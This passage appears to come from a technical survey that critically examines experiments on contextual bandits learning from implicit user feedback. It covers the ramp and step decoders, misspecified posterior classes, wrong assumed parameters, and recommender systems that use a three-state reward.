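The spread between runs does not support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the ramp beats the step "by a clear margin". The difference in accuracy is 3.3 points for explore-then-exploit, with a standard error of about 2.6, and 0.9 points for inverse-gap weighting, with a standard error of 2.7. The strongest of the four comparisons is average reward under inverse-gap weighting, where the difference is 1.9 standard errors. With so few runs, a difference would have to be about three standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level.

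The experiment also does not test the step at $\theta/\alpha=1$, where it is fragile in theory. With exact posteriors, a right guess has posterior 1 and a wrong guess has posterior 1/9. The experiment's 14 candidate positions for the step lie between 0.33 and 0.65, well inside the gap between these posteriors. A step there has a margin for error on both sides, so by our earlier argument it should do about as well as the ramp. The paper lists the candidate settings for both decoders but not how the final ones were chosen. Choosing by accuracy would require true labels, which a learner in this setting never has.

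The difference between the two algorithms is much clearer. With the ramp, inverse-gap weighting is 14.4 points more accurate than explore-then-exploit, which is nearly five standard errors. The theorems give both algorithms the same rate, but explore-then-exploit fixes its policy after the random phase, while inverse-gap weighting keeps learning from proxies for another 55,000 rounds.

The experiment also used far less exploration than the theorem prescribes. With its constants set to 1 and a million candidate posteriors, the theorem gives about 36,000 random rounds for learning the posterior, but Zhang and colleagues used 5,000. It also gives a $\gamma$ of about 17, while theirs grew to about 775. At $\gamma=17$, even a learner with perfect predictions would guess wrong in a third of rounds, so it could not average a reward of 0.74. At least on this task, the theorem's settings explore far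 more than necessary.

### Simulated users who write remarks

The second experiment in the 2024 paper resembles the running example. Zhang and colleagues took 20,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For each question, a language model with 32 billion parameters wrote one answer and a model with half a billion parameters wrote four. The experiment counted only the large model's answer as satisfying the user, so choosing at random earned an average reward of 0.2. The large model also simulated the user, writing the user's next remark from a prompt that contained the question, the answer and whether the user was satisfied.

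The learner answered 10,000 questions at random and used inverse-gap weighting with the ramp for the rest. Zhang and colleagues present the result as a learning curve and report that the algorithm learns effectively from the remarks. They did not run the step decoder on these data.

Two features of the design make the result hard to interpret. First, the posterior model started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which can already tell thanks from a complaint. The MNIST networks had to work out the meaning of images, but this experiment doesn't show that a learner could do the same with unfamiliar remarks. Second, the simulated user sees the answer and can mention its content in a complaint. The remark then depends on the answer as well as the reward, which violates the independence assumption.

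The settings depart from the theory too. Only one answer in five is right, so $\alpha$ could be 1, but Zhang and colleagues set it to $K/2=2.5$, with $\theta=1$. The formula for $\sigma$ then gives 0, and the theorem does not apply. They set $\sigma$ to 0.1 by hand, which gives a ramp from 0.3 to 0.4. This decoder is still sensible because, if remarks don't reveal the answer, the exact posterior is 0.25 after a failure and 1 after a success, on either side of the ramp.

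On both datasets, the average proxy stayed below the average true reward. Zhang and colleagues say this matches their lemma that the proxy never exceeds the reward. But when exactly one answer is right and the posterior is exact, the proxy equals the reward in every round. The gap in these plots must therefore come from errors in the learned posterior, which the lemma does not cover.

### Conversations with several steps

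The synthetic task in the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues has random rewards. The learner makes three choices in a row, each from five actions. In a good state, the first action leads to another good state with probability 0.9, and each of the other four does so with probability 0.1. A bad state leads only to bad states. In a good final state, the first action succeeds with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1. In a bad final state, every action fails. The feedback equals the reward in 70% of episodes and is reversed in the other 30%, and the context shows which case applies.

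The best policy has an expected reward of $0.9^3=0.729$, compared with about 0.018 for random choice. After 40,000 episodes of policy learning, the algorithm's average reward was about 0.7. Here the lemma does predict a gap between proxy and reward, because the four worse actions have an ideal proxy of 0 but a true mean reward of 0.1. As expected, the gap closed as the learner stopped choosing these actions.

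The learning curve leaves out the episodes used for preparation. The algorithm first used 5,000 episodes to learn to reach each of the two final states, then collected 5,000 records at each, for a total of at least 20,000 earlier episodes, many with low rewards. The learner also had ideal prior knowledge, because the design fixes $\alpha=1.3$, $\theta=0.9$ and the success probability $c=0$ in the bad state.

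In the other 2026 experiment, an assistant books restaurants and cinema tickets. It first chooses a clarifying question, then one of five bookings, only one of which is correct. Each wrong booking differs from the correct one in a single detail, such as the time or the cuisine. The assistant answered 500 requests at random to learn the posterior, then trained its policy on about 3,200 more. Its average reward reached 0.95 out of a maximum of 1.

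This experiment tests the decoder more than the algorithm with the $T^{3/4}$ bound. Each state is a whole dialogue, so Zhang and colleagues could not train a policy to reach each one and used random exploration instead. They also updated the policy with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that the theorem does not cover. The remarks are unusually easy to decode. The printed prompts for generating them include only whether the user is satisfied and a general reason, with no details of the request or the booking. Given the reward, the remarks therefore depend on neither the context nor the action. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated the remarks and was also the starting point for the model trained to decode them.

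### Recommender systems and a third kind of reward

Maghakian and colleagues tested the earlier step decoder, with its threshold at twice the action's probability. In one simulation with 100 users and 100 words, half the users gave every word the opposite meaning from the other half. The learner's model placed users and words on a plane, where both separated cleanly into two groups. This is good evidence that the posterior can reveal users' personal feedback styles when each word has a definite meaning for each user.

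Another experiment used a real image recommendation system with hundreds of millions of users, who could click, like, dislike or do nothing. The two-state decoder, which assumes that a user is either satisfied or not, sometimes steered recommendations toward images that drew dislikes.

To see why, suppose that one of ten images delights a user, one offends them and eight leave them indifferent. If images are chosen at random, a delighted remark always follows the first image and an offended one always follows the second. Each image therefore has a posterior of 1 after its reaction, compared with 1/8 for each of the other eight after indifference. The decoder gives delight and offence the same proxy of 1. If offence and indifference both count as failure, this example violates independence because the kind of failure depends on the image.

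Maghakian and colleagues therefore added a third reward state. Their decoder uses known negative signals, such as dislikes, to tell offended users from delighted ones. In a simulation where only 20% of dissatisfied users' reactions were dislikes and the rest were ambiguous skips, it still learned to avoid offending users. It needed more data when there were fewer dislikes.

The table compares both decoders with the system's hand-designed reward on millions of recorded interactions. A value of 1 means no change, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

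| Decoder | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |
| Three states | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |

The two-state decoder clearly increased dislikes. The three-state decoder's intervals all include 1, so the results do not show whether it was better or worse than the hand-designed reward. Maghakian and colleagues call the two equivalent beside the table, but write in their discussion that the new method outperforms the baseline. Matching a reward that engineers had refined by hand is still useful, because the decoder learned without that reward.

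A second comparison, with a bandit that treats clicks as rewards, is more favourable to the three-state decoder. According to the caption, the figures are relative to that bandit, but the bandit's own click figure is 0.979 rather than 1, so they must use another baseline. If the baseline is the same for both methods, the decoder had about 30% fewer dislikes, 7% more likes and 3% more clicks than the bandit.

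These are the only results here from real users, and nothing in the system guarantees that the theory's assumptions hold. For example, people click by accident, so a click does not determine the reward. Nobody observed the users' true satisfaction, so Maghakian and colleagues had to judge the decoders by the same ambiguous signals that the decoders take as input.

Their third test simulated news recommendations from Facebook posts by five American news outlets. The simulation drew each reaction from probabilities that depended only on the type of reader and the reader's satisfaction, so independence held by construction. The three-state decoder, with "angry" as its known negative signal, performed consistently for all five reader groups. A bandit that maximised emoji reactions also maximised dissatisfaction for readers of CBS News and CNN, and one that maximised comments did the same for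 readers of ABC News, Fox News and *The New York Times*.

### When the posterior class is wrong

The theorem for explore-then-exploit assumes that the class $H$ contains the true posterior $h^*$. Suppose it doesn't, and that even with unlimited data, the fitted posterior of the sent reply has an average absolute error of $\eta$ under random replies. The earlier guarantee for an average error $e$ added $2Ke/\sigma$ to the regret per round. Replacing $e$ with $\eta$ gives

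$$\text{extra regret}\le\frac{2K\eta}{\sigma}\,T$$

In the running example, $\eta=0.01$ gives $K\eta/\sigma=0.33$ per round. With the factor of 2, the limit is 0.65, which is worse than the 0.475 that the assistant would lose by sending random replies. More random rounds do not help, because $\eta$ does not depend on $N$.

The actual loss depends on how the error is distributed. If the first reply's posterior is 0.01 too low after every success, its mean proxy falls from 0.8 to 0.735. The other replies still have a mean proxy of 0, so the assistant still chooses the first reply, which is correct, and loses nothing.

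Now suppose the fit is exact for 64% of questions, but for the other 36% it is wrong after every success. It puts the first reply's posterior at the bottom of the ramp, which is 0.1225 too low, and the third reply's posterior too high by the same amount. Under random replies, 20% of rounds are successes of the first reply and 2.5% are successes of the third. The average error over all questions is therefore about

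$$0.36\times0.225\times0.1225\approx0.01$$

as before. But every proxy is now 0 for 36% of questions, and the assistant has no basis for choosing a reply to them. It loses about 0.17 a round overall if it picks at random there, and 0.25 if it happens to pick the third or fourth reply. The bound of 0.65 is loose, but an average error of 0.01 really can be expensive.

A designer can detect this failure by setting aside some random rounds and testing how well $\hat h$ predicts the assistant's replies in them, since those replies are known. If a larger class predicts them clearly better, the original class was too small.

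### When F does not contain the surrogate

Inverse-gap weighting also assumes that $F$ contains the surrogate reward function $\underline f$. If the closest function in $F$ differs from $\underline f$ by up to $\varepsilon$, the argument for ordinary misspecification applies with $\underline f$ in place of $f^*$, and the mismatch adds regret of order $\varepsilon\sqrt K\,T$. With four replies and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this term is 0.1 per round.

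This can happen even when $F$ contains the true rewards. Suppose users' expertise $x$ ranges from 0 to 1. A simple reply satisfies them with probability $0.8-0.6x$, a technical reply satisfies them with probability $0.2+0.6x$, and two other replies never satisfy them. The first two probabilities are linear in $x$ and always add up to 1. The larger is at least 0.5, so the designer can set $\alpha=1$ and $\theta=0.5$.

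The ramp then runs from 0.417 to 0.5. For users with $x$ below 0.5, the simple reply is best and its surrogate equals its true mean reward. Above $x=0.5$, it is no longer best and its surrogate falls steeply from 0.5, reaching 0 at $x=0.64$. Even the best straight-line fit to the surrogate is off by about 0.18 at some $x$. The misspecification term is therefore of order 0.36 per round, although the class fits the true mean rewards exactly.

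As with any misspecified class, the loss may be smaller than the bound. If users are spread evenly, the best-fitting lines for the two surrogates cross at $x=0.5$, where the better reply changes, so a policy that follows them loses nothing. Explore-then-exploit does not need the surrogate assumption, because it compares policies directly. The decoder that uses the largest entry of the posterior does not need it either.

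### When α or θ is wrong

Suppose the four replies have mean rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, but the designer still assumes $\alpha=1.3$ and $\theta=0.8$. The means sum to 1.3, so $\alpha$ is right and only $\theta$ is too high. After a success, the best reply's posterior is $0.5/1.3=0.385$. This is below 0.493, where the ramp starts, so every ideal proxy is 0 and the assistant learns nothing. Inverse-gap weighting then sends each reply a quarter of the time and loses an average of 0.175 a round. Explore-then-exploit chooses among policies with equal estimates and could lose up to 0.3.

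Correcting $\theta$ to 0.5 makes the theorem apply, but only just. The gap between success and failure is now so narrow ($\sigma$ is 0.007) that an error of 0.001 in the posterior can change the proxy by 0.14. Over a billion rounds, explore-then-exploit would need to send random replies in about 44% of rounds, compared with 7% in the running example.

Setting $\alpha$ too low can do more damage. Suppose the true mean rewards are those of the swapped version of the running example, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, which sum to 2.7, and the designer again assumes $\alpha=1.3$ and $\theta=0.8$. Failures are now the rare event, and the first reply accounts for $0.8/1.3=61.5\%$ of them. Under the ramp, this concentration counts as success, so the first reply gets a mean proxy of 0.8 and the others get 0. The assistant therefore learns to send the worst reply and loses 0.7 a round, compared with 0.225 for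 random replies.

The first mistake is also easier for the designer to notice, because proxies that are almost always 0 are a sign that something is wrong. With the second, the proxies rise as the assistant learns, just as they would if it were succeeding.

### When remarks depend on the reply

Under the independence assumption, a reply can affect the remark only through the reward. To measure a violation, suppose that for each reply and reward, changing at most a fraction $\delta$ of the remarks would make their distribution independent of the reply. These changes would affect at most a fraction $\delta$ of the random rounds, so they would move the posterior of the sent reply by at most $2\delta$ on average.

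Even if the assistant learns the actual posterior perfectly, it therefore has an error of up to $2\delta$ relative to the posterior that the theory needs. Under another policy, this average can be $K$ times as large, and the ramp magnifies it by up to $1/\sigma$. The altered remarks themselves can add another $\delta$ to the error in a policy's value. Counting the errors for both the chosen policy and the best one gives

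$$\text{extra regret}\le\left(\frac{4K}{\sigma}+2\right)\delta\,T$$

In the running example, the factor is about 133. If one remark in a thousand breaks the rule, the bound allows an extra 0.13 of regret per round.

Such remarks can reverse the ranking, depending on which replies they favour. Suppose users quote the third reply whenever it fails and never quote the others. A quotation shows which reply the assistant sent, so the posterior and the proxy are both 1, even though the user was dissatisfied. The third reply fails 90% of the time, so its mean proxy is 0.9, while the first reply's is still 0.8. The assistant therefore switches to the third reply and loses 0.7 a round.

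If dissatisfied users quoted every reply equally often, the first reply would still have the highest mean proxy, whatever the quoting rate. At a rate of 50%, for example, its mean proxy would be 0.9, compared with at most 0.45 for the others. This may be why the chatbot experiment worked even though the simulated users could mention the answer.

In the extreme case, the feedback always contains the action. The posterior of the sent reply is then 1 in every round, so every proxy is 1 and the ramp decoder learns nothing. Xie and colleagues studied such feedback in 2022, before the ramp existed, and measured how much it harms the original 2021 algorithm by Xie, Langford and colleagues. That algorithm assumes the feedback depends only on the reward, and it chooses a policy and a decoder that together maximize the decoded reward relative to random play.

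A small example shows what goes wrong. The context is a number from 1 to 10, and the right action is to repeat it. The feedback is the action, plus 1 if the action was right, with 10 followed by 1. The best policy produces every number equally often, and so does random play, so no decoder can tell them apart and the objective is 0. A policy that always answers 1 does better. It is right only a tenth of the time, but it produces the feedback 1 in 90% of rounds, compared with 10% under random play. A decoder that treats 1 as success gives it an objective of 0.8. (The paper gives 0.9 with a decoder for the number 2, but that calculation treats every answer as right. The conclusion is the same.)

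Xie and colleagues then ran the 2021 algorithm and their own on 271 classification datasets. The feedback in each round was the predicted class and whether it was correct. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | All 271 datasets | The 83 with at least 70,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with observed rewards | 58.0% | 58.4% |
| Xie and colleagues, 2022 | 35.7% | 50.1% |
| Always the same class | 25.3% | 22.6% |
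| The 2021 algorithm | 15.7% | 11.9% |

The 2021 algorithm did worse than a fixed guess, and more data did not help. The 2022 method learns a separate decoder for each action, so it can handle feedback that contains the action. It performed nearly as well as the bandit with observed rewards only on large datasets.

In a second test, the algorithms had to use simulated brain scans to identify which of three digits a person was imagining. The feedback mixed the person's perception of the guess with their judgment of whether it was right. The 2021 algorithm stayed at chance, about 33% accuracy. The 2022 method reached 89% with 1% noise in the feedback and 64% with 10% noise.

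The 2022 method cannot simply replace the ramp, because it requires feedback that does not depend on the context once the action and reward are fixed. The MNIST experiment violates this condition, since an image of a 4 means success after a 3 and failure after a 5. Maghakian and colleagues note that in practice feedback can depend on both the user and the content. They consider the general case intractable but think a restricted form of joint dependence might be learnable.
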